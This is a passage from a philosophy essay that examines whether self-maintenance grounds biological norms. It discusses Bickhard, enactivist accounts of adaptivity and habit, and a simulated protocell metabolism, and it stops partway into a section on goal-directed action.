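The most direct objection to Bickhard's model is that a condition for persisting is just a fact about what happens. For example, an ice sheet's white surface reflects sunlight and is high enough to stay in cold air. The ice thereby helps maintain the cold it depends on. It would melt if its surface darkened enough, but nobody concludes from this that the surface ought to be white.

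Organisational theorists can answer that an ice sheet, like a flame, has no mutually dependent parts, so its surface has no function. This excludes the ice sheet, but it doesn't explain why mutual dependence should make the difference. The causes that keep a cell together are more intricate, and more of them are inside it, but they are still causes. If "without this, the ice would melt" is only a fact, it isn't obvious why "without this, the cell would fall apart" becomes a norm when the cell has made the part.

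Bickhard says in a footnote to *The interactivist model* that stability is not itself normative. Functions emerge in relation to it, and contributions to it "make a difference in how the world proceeds". Function is therefore always relative to a system. A parasite's hooks may be functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host, and neither description is the correct one overall.

However, relative standards are easy to define. A candle's burning also brings its end nearer, so we could define a "function" relative to extinction too. Bickhard can argue that choosing persistence is not arbitrary by appealing to the loop between a contribution and its effects. A contribution that helps a system last also helps explain why the system is still there to go on making it, while one that helps end the system does not. This gives persistence a special place in the explanation that no observer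 assigned to it, and a biologist studying a cell probably could not do without it.

The asymmetry that Bickhard finds in thermodynamics separates what maintains a flame from what puts it out, but it does not yet show which of the two is good. Van Benthem describes a theory with a single axiom, that *P* applies either to exactly the things *L* applies to or to exactly the things *L* does not apply to. If *L* means "contributes to the system's upkeep" and *P* means "good", the axiom ties goodness to upkeep. But it would also be true if the good things were exactly those that do not contribute to upkeep, including everything that destroys the system. To call maintaining the flame a success, we have to add that persisting is the thing to succeed at.

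Rider offers organisational theorists a different defence. He thinks their theory is closer to a very general model, which deliberately leaves out detail, than to a definition, so critics are wrong to try to refute it with counterexamples. Biologists should instead judge it by how well it guides more specific models and experiments. That may well justify speaking of functions, but a model can help predict what a cell will do without establishing that the cell ought to do it. Rider's defence supports the claim that self-maintenance sets a non-arbitrary standard, but it doesn't support the stronger claims.

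### Who benefits?

In *Normativity*, Allen and Bickhard (2011) make the stronger claim that anything that helps to keep itself going has a "normative stake" in its existence. They count candle flames as normative, though not as agents. But a stake normally belongs to someone who can gain or lose, and a flame's need for upkeep does not show that it loses anything by going out.

*On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) addresses this gap, arguing that a process has a purpose only if it serves the good of some beneficiary. Without a beneficiary, an account supplies only a conditional explanation, which states that one thing could not happen without another. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation. Organisational theorists can deny that heart attacks are a purpose of the heart because they do not maintain it. García-Valdecasas would reply that maintenance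 matters only if it is good for someone, and that their theory assumes it is good without arguing for it.

A set of three kinds of molecule, A, B and C, produces more of itself if A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. García-Valdecasas denies that anything benefits from this, because the new A molecules are not the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction. This argument seems to rule out benefit to a living cell too, since a cell also replaces its molecules. If a cell can benefit even though its molecules change, something other than the survival of particular molecules must make it a single individual.

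García-Valdecasas argues that teleodynamics, a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, supplies what is missing. Self-organising processes tend to use up whatever drives them, as a candle flame uses up its wax, but Deacon proposes that two such processes could limit each other. In his imaginary example, the autogen, molecules in a set speed up one another's production, and one by-product assembles itself into a shell. Shells form most readily where the reactions run fastest, so they tend to enclose the molecules that sustain the reactions. The closed shell then stops the process. If something breaks the shell open where raw materials are available, the reactions restart and build a new shell, or several if the pieces have drifted apart.

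The autogen is a better candidate for an individual than the three molecules because its reactions and shell limit each other, and the arrangement survives damage and a complete change of materials. According to García-Valdecasas, this whole is the beneficiary, and its parts work for its sake.

Teleodynamics thus helps identify which thing benefits, if anything does, but it is less successful in showing that being repaired is a benefit. A chemist could describe how the shell breaks and closes without supposing that the autogen is better off closed. García-Valdecasas considers the charge that the theory assumes benefit from the start, and replies that benefit still needs a physical explanation. But the physical explanation covers only the repair. To call the repair good for the autogen, we have to count its persistence as good for it, as we did with the cell.

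Bickhard's view that functions are relative to systems also identifies who benefits, and does so more simply. The beneficiary is whichever far-from-equilibrium system the contribution helps to maintain. But this doesn't explain why that system should be treated as having a good. One possible reason is that a bacterium, unlike a flame, changes its behaviour when things go wrong. However, a bacterium that swims towards saccharin is failing by the standard of persistence, yet its receptors detect nothing wrong.

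### Ruling out without recommending

Even if persistence is a standard for the system itself, it may be a very limited one. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, examines this problem in enactivism, the approach to mind that Varela and others developed from the idea of autopoiesis. In its most precise formulations, enactive normativity is purely proscriptive, meaning that it rules out states that would take the organism outside the conditions in which it can survive but does not treat any of the states that keep it alive as better than the others.

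A well-fed otter that repeatedly slides down a muddy bank is in no danger, and neither is an otter asleep nearby. If the only norm is to stay alive, both otters meet it equally well. Curiosity, play and the effort to become good at something occur mostly when an animal is fed and safe, so a norm of this kind does not apply to much of the behaviour that Bickhard's theory eventually aims to explain.

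Barrett thinks Weber and Varela confused the issue when they said that organisms have a purpose of their own. They moved from Jonas's point that an organism's existence is precarious to the idea that the organism is concerned for its existence and affirms itself by continuing to exist. Barrett doubts that precariousness supports the claim that organisms value their existence. Something can be at constant risk of ending without valuing anything, and a candle flame is an obvious example.

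Di Paolo later added that organisms monitor their own condition and act to correct it before they reach the limit. A state that is drifting towards death can then count as worse than one that is not. Barrett takes this to mean that the organism still aims only to restore itself, never to become something new, and that if it works better afterwards, that is luck. Barrett also points out a problem with Di Paolo's definitions, which seem to imply that nothing an organism does while safely within its limits is behaviour.

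Enactivists could respond by adding positive norms, such as a norm of growth or enrichment. They hesitate, as Barrett recognizes, because they hold that an autonomous system generates its own norms, and a theorist who adds growth appears to be supplying a norm from outside. An organism might instead acquire further, instrumental norms through goals it develops. Persistence would then be the source of some norms without being the standard for all of them.

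### Why be a self-maintainer?

The claim that the standard gives the system a reason faces an objection familiar from ethics. Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, among others, have tried to derive norms from the nature of agency. Roughly, they argue that anyone who acts must have a certain aim, and is therefore subject to the norms that go with it. David Enoch objected in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that this leaves open why anyone should be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who does almost everything an agent does but lacks that aim. If told that he is failing as an agent, the shmagent can reply that he never wanted to be one. Similarly, even if playing chess involves trying to checkmate the opponent, this gives someone a reason to try only if they have a reason to play.

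The same objection applies to living things. A living thing must take in energy and repair itself to stay alive, but someone can accept this and still ask why it should stay alive.

Defenders of the argument from agency answer that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess, because even asking for a reason to be an agent is something an agent does. Enoch responds that being unable to leave a game does not give a player a reason to win it.

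Self-maintenance is a weaker basis for norms than agency, because a person can ask whether to keep living and act on the answer. A hunger striker knows what a human body requires and refuses it for a political end. The body's requirements are one consideration, and the striker judges that another matters more. That judgment may be mistaken, but the mistake isn't about what kind of system a body is.

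A bacterium cannot ask the question, so it escapes Enoch's objection. But that same inability makes it doubtful that bacteria have reasons, since a reason is something that a creature can at least respond to as counting for or against an action. Bickhard's theory of learning does not need reasons at this level, because it requires only that an organism's activities can turn out well or badly for it, and that the organism can act differently when they turn out badly.

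## Goals, presuppositions and error

Persistence is a standard for a whole organism over its whole life, and a single action rarely decides whether the organism meets it. A bacterium can survive swimming the wrong way for a second, and it can dry out an hour later even if it swam the right way. Bickhard can call a particular swim a failure only if he connects the standard for the organism to what it is doing at that moment.

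### What a selected activity presupposes

When a bacterium selects swimming over tumbling, swimming helps keep it alive only if there is more food ahead. Bickhard calls this condition a functional presupposition of the swimming. Functional presuppositions are the conditions that must hold for a selected activity to succeed, whether or not the system represents them. In the same sense, a camper who pitches a tent in a dry riverbed presupposes that no flood is coming, even without thinking about floods.

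The presupposition that swimming up a gradient will feed a bacterium is true for sugar but false for saccharin. Bickhard stresses that the bacterium "knows nothing of sugar or gradients". Its success depends on the chemical relations between the cell and its surroundings. He nevertheless regards the presupposition's capacity to be true or false as the most primitive form of representation.

We can accept that the swim fails without accepting that the bacterium represents its surroundings. "The presupposition is false" may mean only that the conditions that would make swimming helpful are absent. Even on this reading, the swim has its own standard of success, which is whether it helps keep this bacterium going here and now. A flame also depends on conditions, but it can only burn, so it does not select among activities.

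A functional presupposition is also very unspecific. For the swim to succeed, there must be sugar ahead, no poison mixed with it, and water thin enough to swim through. If the bacterium starves, at least one of these conditions failed, but its starvation does not show which one.

### The frog, the fly and the hawk

A bacterium's receptors trigger its response directly. Direct triggering is not enough for a frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk at the same moment. The frog could flick its tongue and eat, or jump into the water. Bickhard argues in *Motivation and Emotion* that the frog's nervous system must somehow indicate both possibilities before it can select one.

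The frog's latest activity sets up these indications. When it scans the scene, its nervous system ends up in one of several states. Suppose that state A usually occurs when a tongue flick would lead to eating, and state B when it would not. The frog needs only a standing link from state A to a tongue flick followed by eating. It does not need to know what distinguishes the two kinds of scene. Bickhard, in *An Integration of Motivation and Cognition*, points out that the frog keeps this link even when it is under water and not looking for flies. Such links can branch, when one state indicates several possibilities, and form chains, when the outcome of one activity makes another possible.

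Now suppose that there is no hawk, and the frog flicks its tongue and misses. If its nervous system had indicated only the flick, the frog could not detect the miss, because the flick took place. Bickhard therefore adds that the nervous system also indicates the internal outcome that usually follows, such as the state that comes with having something in the mouth. When that outcome does not occur, the frog can respond to the mismatch by trying again or moving to a place where the flies are slower or more numerous. Bickhard calls this system-detectable error. A bacterium swimming towards saccharin is also in error, but only an observer can detect the error.

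Bickhard considers this a major advantage over theories in which an internal state represents whatever it corresponds to. A theory of representation has to allow for three cases: a correct representation, an incorrect one, and none at all. But a correspondence either exists or doesn't, so it allows for only two. If a horse on a dark night activates someone's representation of a cow, the theory has to explain why the state still means "cow". Some theorists appeal to the state's evolutionary or learning history, others to what would have activated it in other circumstances. Bickhard objects that the animal has no access to such facts, so only an outside observer could discover the mistake. His frog compares the internal state it expected with the one that occurred, and it has access to both.

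This also limits which errors the frog can detect. Suppose a child tosses it a small lead pellet that feels just like a fly in its mouth. The frog gets the outcome it expected, so it detects no error. If it ignores the hawk and catches a real fly, the tongue flick again goes as expected, and then the hawk eats the frog. If it jumps into the water to escape the shadow of a toy kite, the shadow disappears as expected, although the frog was never in danger and has lost a meal.

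### Goals without representation

Bickhard explains representation by how animals select activities, and he explains selection partly by their goals. The frog, for example, selects the activity whose expected outcome is relevant to its current goals. We usually think of a goal as a future state that someone has in mind, which would make it a representation. If every goal were a representation, the theory would be circular.

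He replies that the goals his account needs are only set points. An animal need only detect whether the condition is met, as with low blood sugar, not represent it. He gives a similar reply about expected outcomes. These are states of the frog's own nervous system, which can indicate them much as a pointer in a computer program picks out a location in memory. The frog would have to represent them if they were states of the outside world. Once an animal can represent things, it can also represent goals, such as getting an ice cream cone.

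This avoids the circle, as long as "detect" means only "respond differently to". But set points are so common that having one cannot be enough for a norm. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a car's cruise control, which adjusts the engine based on the difference between the car's speed and the speed the driver wants. On a very steep hill the difference may persist, yet nothing has gone wrong for the car. If missing a set point is a failure for the frog, something besides the set point must make it a failure. Bickhard proposes that this is the self-maintaining organism that the set point serves.

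Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also argue that a goal needs a place in a larger organisation. They reject many theorists' definition of a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move, as a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom. They object that wherever a system ended up would then be its goal, so it could never fail, and that the main goal of every living thing would be to die, since all living things end up dead.

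They require instead that failure affect what the agent does next. It may adjust its movements, try another means, or give up the goal for another that fits its wider aims. A robot that stops, or only labels the result "failed", is indifferent to its failure. In their main example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest tries the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and then a café, and the goal of finding the drink would fail only if every way of getting it failed. That goal is itself a means to others, such as feeling at ease in company. At the top of this hierarchy is the self-maintenance of the agent's whole organisation of behaviour, which they ground in habits.

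An engineer could program a robot to adjust its movements and change its methods after a failure, so these changes do not by themselves make the failure matter to the robot. Barandiaran and Rama also link each goal to the agent's self-maintenance.

However, some errors are obvious without a link to survival. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants of about eight to twelve months. An adult hides a toy in one place several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in a second place while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for the first place again. The error becomes more reliable with more trials at the first place, and infants who are allowed to stand during the later trials do significantly better. The infant's hand gets to the place it was heading for, but the reach is clearly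 a mistake because the infant does not find the toy.

### The argument, premise by premise

The steps from self-maintenance to instrumental norms can be set out as an argument:

1. A self-maintaining system succeeds, by a standard no observer chose, if it goes on existing.
2. Some of these systems select among activities, and what they select affects whether they go on existing.
3. A selected activity helps the system to go on existing only under certain conditions, which may fail to hold.
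4. Set points steer the selection, and reaching them usually helps the system to go on existing.
5. A standard that applies to an end also applies to the means to that end.

Therefore, an activity is right if it helps the system to reach its set point, and wrong if it does not.

The doubts about Hume's argument and about whether persistence is good for anything also apply to the first premise. That premise is only that the standard is not arbitrary, so "right" in the conclusion can mean only that the activity meets a non-arbitrary standard, not that the frog has a reason to act.

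Bacteria and frogs clearly satisfy the second premise. "Select" means only that internal processes determine which activity comes next, so a thermostat selects too. The first premise excludes the thermostat because its switching doesn't help keep it in existence.

The third premise allows for error, which most philosophers think a norm requires. *Teleology and Normativity* (Silverstein, 2016) explains why some other attempts to base norms on the nature of a thing have trouble allowing for error. For Aristotle, the capacity to see makes something an eye and also makes it a good eye, so a blind eye is an eye in name only and there are no truly bad eyes. Bickhard avoids this problem for actions, because the turning of the flagella makes something a swim, while its effect on the bacterium makes it a success. A bacterium can therefore swim normally and still fail. The problem returns for the organism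 as a whole, because a bacterium that has entirely failed to maintain itself is dead, which leaves no bacterium to count as a failed one.

The fourth premise is empirical. It is plausible for blood sugar, since animals die without fuel. Natural selection presumably explains why set points tend to match needs, but the premise requires only that they usually match.

The fifth premise is much too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reviews several principles by which an "ought" or a reason might carry over from ends to means. Suppose I ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the fare is more than I would earn. If I can take free passage on a ship, I ought not to fly. Restricting the principle to necessary means may not solve the problem. Suppose Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only by accepting the commission,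 but would probably never write the review if he accepted. It is then doubtful that he ought to accept.

Suppose that a reason to do something were also a reason to do whatever is necessary for it and whatever is sufficient for it. Then a reason to do one thing would be a reason to do anything at all. For example, say I have a reason to post a letter. Posting the letter necessarily involves doing at least one of two things, posting it or burning it, so I would have a reason to do at least one of them. Burning the letter is sufficient for that, so I would have a reason to burn it.

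Catching the fly is one way for the frog to raise its blood sugar, but a very bad one when a hawk is overhead. It is also usually unnecessary, because there will be other flies. The fifth premise should therefore be that an activity is a better or worse means depending on how well it serves the end, given its risks and the alternatives.

The argument still has a gap after this repair. A standard based on persistence applies to a set point only if reaching that set point helps the organism persist. The premises therefore support a norm only for activities that serve a *useful* set point, but the conclusion covers every set point. In a footnote, Bickhard describes success as relative to "contributing toward goal attainment, or, more generally," to the organism's well-being. The phrase "more generally" implies that reaching a goal is one way of doing well, which is true only if the goal is good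 for the organism.

### Success and coherence

Philosophers who discuss instrumental rationality often use a different standard, coherence, which requires people to take what they believe to be the means to their ends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman intends to drink a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. If she mixes it with tonic, she is coherent, but she does not get a gin and tonic. Now suppose she still intends to have the drink and believes that she must pour from this bottle, but refuses to pour. She is incoherent, even though refusing saves her from drinking petrol.

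The argument from self-maintenance supports a standard of success, but not one of coherence among attitudes. Whether a functional presupposition is true depends on the surroundings, whatever the organism believes. System-detectable error is a mismatch between an expected outcome and an actual one, as when the frog misses the fly. In an incoherent person, the conflict is among attitudes, because the person intends an end and believes it requires some means, but doesn't intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* says the person can resolve this by intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the belief. A frog that has missed a fly can't fix the error by changing its attitudes, because it still needs to catch a fly.

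Korsgaard (2024) connects the two standards more closely. *How We Can Be Free* distinguishes wanting an end from willing it, which means setting oneself to bring it about. Someone who merely wants to be healthy need not exercise, but someone who wills to be healthy must take the means, because setting oneself to cause something already involves setting oneself to use the available causes. The plan to exercise in order to be healthy expresses a reason only if the person wills health and exercise promotes it.

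Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, holds that if we have no reason to will an end, we have no reason to take the means. She also makes the stronger claim that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are some ends we are required to have. By this test, a set point gives an animal no reason to act. Bickhard's theory identifies an end that every organism depends on, but it does not show that any organism is required to pursue that end.

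Korsgaard's critics doubt that willing an end can have this force. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, is sceptical that there is any instrumental norm, and holds that a genuine norm must be possible to violate. If willing the end includes willing the means, a person who does not will the means has not willed the end, and so seems to have violated nothing. Korsgaard answers that an attempt to will something can fall short of the standard that defines willing. She also allows that an action can be more or less fully an action. Silverstein replies that, on this view, a worse action is less fully an action, so the standard for actions applies to it less.

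Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, questions whether choosing an end involves a normative commitment. For example, a smoker may think smoking is foolish and still be very resourceful at finding a lighter.

Korsgaard thinks that both humans and other animals can act. Kohler (2021) explains that on her view instinct plays the role of the will in other animals, so their actions can also succeed or fail by standards that belong to action itself. This brings her view closer to Bickhard's account of the frog, but an animal acting on instinct does not have to reconcile its intentions with its beliefs about means.

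Self-maintenance might still support coherence indirectly. An animal that can make plans will probably live longer if its means generally fit its ends, so the capacity for coherence could have a function, as the heart does. Joseph Raz holds a related view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. For Raz, incoherence is a sign that a person's rational capacities are not working properly, but this does not mean the person always has a reason to be coherent. Someone who cannot shake off an intention to kill the boss does nothing worthwhile by buying poison to carry it out. The encyclopedia notes a problem with this view. People who notice their own incoherence feel some pressure to change their minds, and a standard of good functioning does not explain why they should.

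### One act, two standards

The gap between set points and survival allows four combinations, which the frog can illustrate:

| What the frog does | Does the expected outcome arrive? | Does this help the frog to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Catches a fly | Yes | Yes |
| Swallows a pellet that feels like a fly | Yes | No |
| Misses a fly | No | No |
| Misses a fly on an angler's hook | No | Yes |

A further check may reveal that something is wrong with the pellet, because it does not raise the frog's blood sugar and the frog stays hungry. But blood sugar is only another internal condition, and a poisoned meal could restore it. More checks can make such mistakes rarer, but none of them measures survival directly.

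Bickhard (2001) points out that a system does better to detect errors through less harmful surrogates than by undergoing the errors themselves. An animal that had to starve before it could detect a lack of food would not benefit from detecting it. Low blood sugar is a surrogate for starvation that the animal can detect while there is still time to eat, but a surrogate can give a false indication of the error it stands for.

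Barandiaran and Rama describe a migratory bird that keeps flying towards a breeding ground where climate change has removed the conditions it needs to breed. The bird may succeed if its goal is to reach that place, but it will fail if its goal is to find somewhere fit for breeding. Its route may be the same in both cases, so the route alone does not show which goal the bird has.

If success is always judged by the organism's survival, swallowing the pellet is simply a failure and goals set no standard of their own. But then the infant who reaches for the wrong hiding place has hardly made a mistake, because finding the toy would do little for the infant's survival. If success is judged by the goal instead, the infant has made a mistake, but so, apparently, has the cruise control when the car slows down on a hill.

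Bickhard could accept both standards, since he holds that a contribution can be functional for a parasite and dysfunctional for its host. But a parasite and its host are both self-maintaining systems, and a set point is not. When the organism needs what a set point regulates, that need explains why missing the set point can be a failure. For a goal the organism could do without, such as finding a hidden toy, the argument so far provides only the kind of standard a driver gives a car.

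## Viability, and norms that do not serve survival

An animal's needs set a standard for what it eats and how warm it stays, but the standard described so far is crude. The cybernetician Ashby represented it as a region in a space of "essential variables", such as temperature and water content, within which the animal stays alive. In this tradition, viability is the range of states and surroundings within which a system can go on existing, and the only norm is to stay within that range. Everything an animal does inside the range is equally acceptable, and leaving it is fatal, so the standard doesn't allow for mistakes that the animal could correct.

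*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) defines adaptivity as an organism's capacity to correct a drift towards death before it is too late. When the organism is close enough to a limit of what it can survive, it distinguishes moving towards that limit from moving away, and it slows or reverses movement towards it. Suppose two lizards have the same high body temperature, but one is heating up on a rock while the other is cooling down in the shade. Both can survive at that temperature, but only the lizard on the rock has something to correct, because it is moving towards its upper limit.

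Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, agree that direction and speed matter, but they object that nobody could measure adaptivity from this definition, because it does not specify how close to the limits of survival is close enough or how to quantify a drift. They also found that some earlier models took these limits as given and studied behaviour that respected them, while others derived the limits from chemistry but included no behaviour. Their own model derives the limits from chemistry and includes behaviour.

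### A simulated metabolism

Barandiaran and Egbert simulated a protocell, a minimal stand-in for a living cell, with only two kinds of chemical. F is food. A is an autocatalyst, a substance that helps to produce more of itself, and it represents the cell's whole metabolism. Two molecules of A can turn one of food into a third A, and the reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile A decays into waste:

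2A + F ⇌ 3A
A → waste

If A and F now stand for concentrations, the rates that they chose give this equation:

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The terms on the right represent growth, the backward reaction and decay, in that order. Growth depends on the square of A but decay only on A, so a protocell with very little autocatalyst loses it faster than it can replace it. When F is 1.4, a protocell that starts above about A = 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below that level dwindles to nothing. When F is less than about 1.1, growth cannot keep up at any concentration, and every protocell dwindles.

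Nobody entered 1.76 into the model as the limit of survival. It follows from the reactions, and this is the sense in which the protocell's metabolism establishes its own norm. The possible combinations of A and F fall into four regions:

| Region | What happens to a protocell there |
|---|---|
| Viable | It stays alive if the food supply stays as it is |
| Precarious | It will die if the food supply stays as it is, but more food could save it |
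| Terminal | It is still alive, but no change in the food supply can save it |
| Dead | It has no autocatalyst left |

The terminal region exists because food can enter only so fast, for instance because the membrane lets only so much through.

A protocell with A at 3 and F at 1 is precarious. It is shrinking but would recover if F rose to 1.4. For each precarious state, Barandiaran and Egbert find the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the protocell back into the viable region before it became terminal. They call the map of these increases the normative field. The required increase is small where A is plentiful, because there is time for the food to rise, and large where both A and F are low. The norm therefore comes in degrees. Barandiaran later used the same measure to define malfunction.

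They then let the protocell swim in surroundings where food is most concentrated at one spot and thins out around it. They define behaviour as following the norm if its effect correlates positively with the normative field. A precarious protocell follows the norm when it swims towards more food and goes against it when it swims towards less.

In one version the protocell runs and tumbles like *E. coli*, with some random error in how it detects changes in the food. Three runs began at different distances from the food. In one, the protocell drifted slightly the wrong way before turning towards the food, but by then A had fallen to about 2, and it died before it reached enough food. Another started in the precarious region, took a wrong turn on its way out and slipped back in, but survived. The third also survived. Three runs are too few to establish how often each outcome occurs, but they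 do include a mistake followed by a recovery, which Ashby's picture left out.

In the other version the protocell always swims straight towards the peak, and it survives from many starting states in which a stationary protocell would die. Barandiaran and Egbert call these states the adaptive region. They call the precarious states from which the protocell dies despite swimming the futile region. By their equations, a protocell that starts with A at 3 and F at 1 shrinks until A is about 2.7 and then recovers. One that starts at the same place with A at 1.5 swims equally well but dies. It follows the norm until it dies, so following the norm does not guarantee survival in this model.

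The model does not remove the doubt about treating persistence as success, because we could draw a field of norms for dying just as precisely. Barandiaran and Egbert answer, drawing on Kant, that norms come from the conditions that make a thing possible, and that at A = 0 there is nothing left for a norm to apply to. That is a reason to measure from survival rather than from death, but it does not show that dying is bad for the protocell, which they admit is too simple to count as a biological individual.

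### Proxies for survival

The normative field also has no effect on what the protocell does. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" because they are facts about what would happen under different conditions, and the protocell's present state doesn't contain those facts. The protocell responds only to food, and swims the same way whether its autocatalyst is plentiful or nearly gone. This works because more food is always better in the model. Barandiaran and Egbert describe this as following a norm blindly, and suggest making the swimming depend on the amount of autocatalyst as well. Many species of bacteria do have a form of chemotaxis that depends on their metabolism.

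*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), which Barrett wrote with two colleagues, is largely about this blindness. They hold that a norm guides behaviour only if the organism responds, at the time, to a difference between better and worse. Lucky accidents do not count, nor do responses that happen to be useful because of past selection or learning. They start from human discomfort, which can make people look for something better before they know what is wrong or what they want to do. A bacterium presumably feels nothing, so Barrett and colleagues look for something that would play the same part without consciousness. Deadly radiation illustrates the gap they want to close. People ought to avoid it to stay alive, but they cannot sense it, so this norm has no influence on them without an instrument.

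They compare three models. The protocell has a norm of its own but cannot detect it. Metal beads in a thin layer of oil have almost the opposite problem. Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and other ecological psychologists, who study how animals and their surroundings work together, apply a high voltage to the oil, and the beads link up into a branching tree. The tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of energy, changes shape to get past obstacles, and sweeps back and forth to collect charge from the surface of the oil.

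The tree's changes, which look like foraging to stay alive, tend to increase the rate at which it produces entropy, and that rate is related to the flow of energy through the tree. Some researchers think that systems far from equilibrium generally change in this way. If they are right, the tree may last only because lasting happens to go with a faster flow of energy in this dish. The tree also has no influence over the voltage, the size of the dish or the thickness of the oil, so it is doubtful that the tree itself is responsible for the foraging.

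Deacon's autogen is a better candidate for an individual, but it does little except rebuild itself. It has nothing like the beads' ability to move towards better conditions while it is intact. *The Challenge of Normativity* adds that the autogen's useful arrangement arose by chance and spread because it lasted, so nothing in it responded to better or worse.

Barrett and colleagues propose that simple organisms use proxies for value. Too many things affect survival, in too many combinations, for a bacterium to track them all. It can instead follow a single gradient, such as food concentration, that usually runs in the same direction as the normative field. They require that the tendency to follow the gradient belong to the processes that make up the organism, and that factors the organism itself influences direct this tendency.

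This accounts well for the bacterium that swims towards saccharin, where the proxy is present without the value. It is less clear that an ordinary bacterium passes the paper's own test. *E. coli* swims towards sugar because its ancestors did so and left more descendants. If selection explains why this gradient stands in for survival, then swimming up it is a useful response left over from the past, which the paper says is not enough. The paper answers a related worry, that the organism detects only the proxy, by arguing that the organism itself makes the gradient a proxy when its self-producing processes direct the response. This reply helps only if a change in the organism's metabolism can change what it swims towards. Bacteria with metabolism-dependent chemotaxis come closest to meeting this condition, because a chemical attracts them only if they can use it.

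All three models concern survival. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the normative field is zero everywhere in the viable region, so nothing a well-supplied protocell does counts as right or wrong.

### Smoking, fasting and chess

People can fail by standards that do not serve survival. Smoking shortens lives, but a smoker can still roll a cigarette badly. A hunger striker who gives in and eats has failed at the strike, even though continuing it may be fatal. Winning at chess doesn't make anyone live longer, but a player can still blunder by losing a queen. Hidden benefits to survival don't explain these standards. Chess may keep the mind active, but losing the queen is a blunder even if a lost game exercises the mind as well as a won one.

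Di Paolo traces such norms to habits and does not try to derive them from metabolism. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, explain that for Di Paolo habits operate within the limits of survival, but those limits leave many ways of living open, so habits can bring in norms of their own. Di Paolo's evidence includes experiments on people whose vision has become distorted. The distortion upsets their usual ways of seeing and moving but poses no direct risk to their metabolism, so what they lose and have to rebuild is something other than physical viability.

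Enactivists think that a habit maintains itself in something like the way a cell does. *Bringing Forth Within* quotes Barandiaran's definition of a habit as a pattern of perceiving and moving that strengthens, through repetition, the mechanisms that produce it. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river, which deepens its bed as it flows and so makes more water flow the same way. A habit also has conditions of viability. A habit of playing the piano each morning, for example, will fade if the player skips too many mornings or sells the piano. Skipping one morning is a small failure by the standard of keeping the habit going, even if it doesn't affect the player's health.

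Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe two computer simulations of this idea. In one, an agent moved around near a light, and stable patterns of behaviour emerged from the history of its movements. The agent had no reward and no internal representation of its surroundings. Some patterns helped others to persist, and some prevented others. In the second simulation, which drew on diabetes, the agent could also sense its own blood sugar. In several trials, the only patterns that lasted were those that kept its blood sugar within safe limits, because a pattern needs reliable conditions to repeat itself.

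The diabetes result suggests why habits might often agree with survival when the state of the body feeds back into them. But smoking also feeds back into the body, and it can last fifty years while doing harm. The simulations do not yet cover habits like that, and Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese list unhealthy habits as a subject for further work.

In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo doubt that anything of this sort could be a norm, because they think norms are essentially social. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody can follow a rule privately, because if nothing beyond the person could show a mistake, whatever seemed right would be right. They argue that enactivists who explain norms without society are committed to treating them as private matters of fact.

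This objection is fairly weak against a protocell, which lives or dies regardless of how things seem to it. It is stronger against a habit. Suppose a violinist's bowing arm slowly slips into a bad angle. Each repetition strengthens the new angle, so the habit now maintains bad bowing. A teacher can hear the mistake, but the habit itself contains no standard by which the change was an error.

Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, also looks beyond the individual, but keeps self-maintenance in the account. Enactivists had extended self-maintenance from the body to a person's sensorimotor identity (an organised way of perceiving and moving) and then to a social identity, and held that each identity sets the norms for maintaining it. Mojica objects that if individuals are by constitution moved to maintain themselves, it is unclear how norms that are not about them could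 move them, or how they could take part in genuinely social interactions. People also acquire habits that have no bearing on who they are. Someone who always puts the left shoe on first could switch to the right and remain the same person.

Mojica's solution is to separate the agent's point of view from the criteria for judging what the agent does. The agent's point of view establishes an interaction that is part of some self-maintaining system. That system, which need not be the agent, sets the criteria. Chess players, for example, keep the game in existence by playing it, teaching it and correcting one another's illegal moves. The practice they maintain determines whether a move is legal, and the player brings the point of view from which the move matters.

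The tobacco trade, however, fits Mojica's account equally well. The trade keeps itself going, each purchase helps, and the smoker buys from their own point of view. More smoking is better by the trade's criteria, but a smoker who quits has not done badly by any standard they have to care about. The account can explain where external criteria come from, but it needs some further way to tell which of them apply to the person.

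The hunger strike raises a different difficulty. It may help keep a political movement alive, but the striker may think it right even if the movement is sure to collapse. Pescador Canales and Mojica have since based moral norms on vulnerability. They argue that because people are precarious and embodied, any interaction between them could change one of them irrevocably. This is a more promising way to explain the striker's view, since the protest is about how some people treat others. The norm still depends on people being precarious, but it concerns what they may do to one another rather than how long each of them survives.

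### What makes an action goal-directed

Smokers, strikers and chess players pursue goals. Barandiaran and Rama give three requirements for goal-directed behaviour: initiation, modulatory execution and termination. Opening a jar of jam involves all three.

Initiation means the goal has begun to shape what the agent does. Someone making toast wants jam, so they reach for the jar. In the paper's own example, a walker happens to find a fifty-euro note in the street. Bending down to pick it up is directed at the note, but finding the note does not turn the walk into a search for money.

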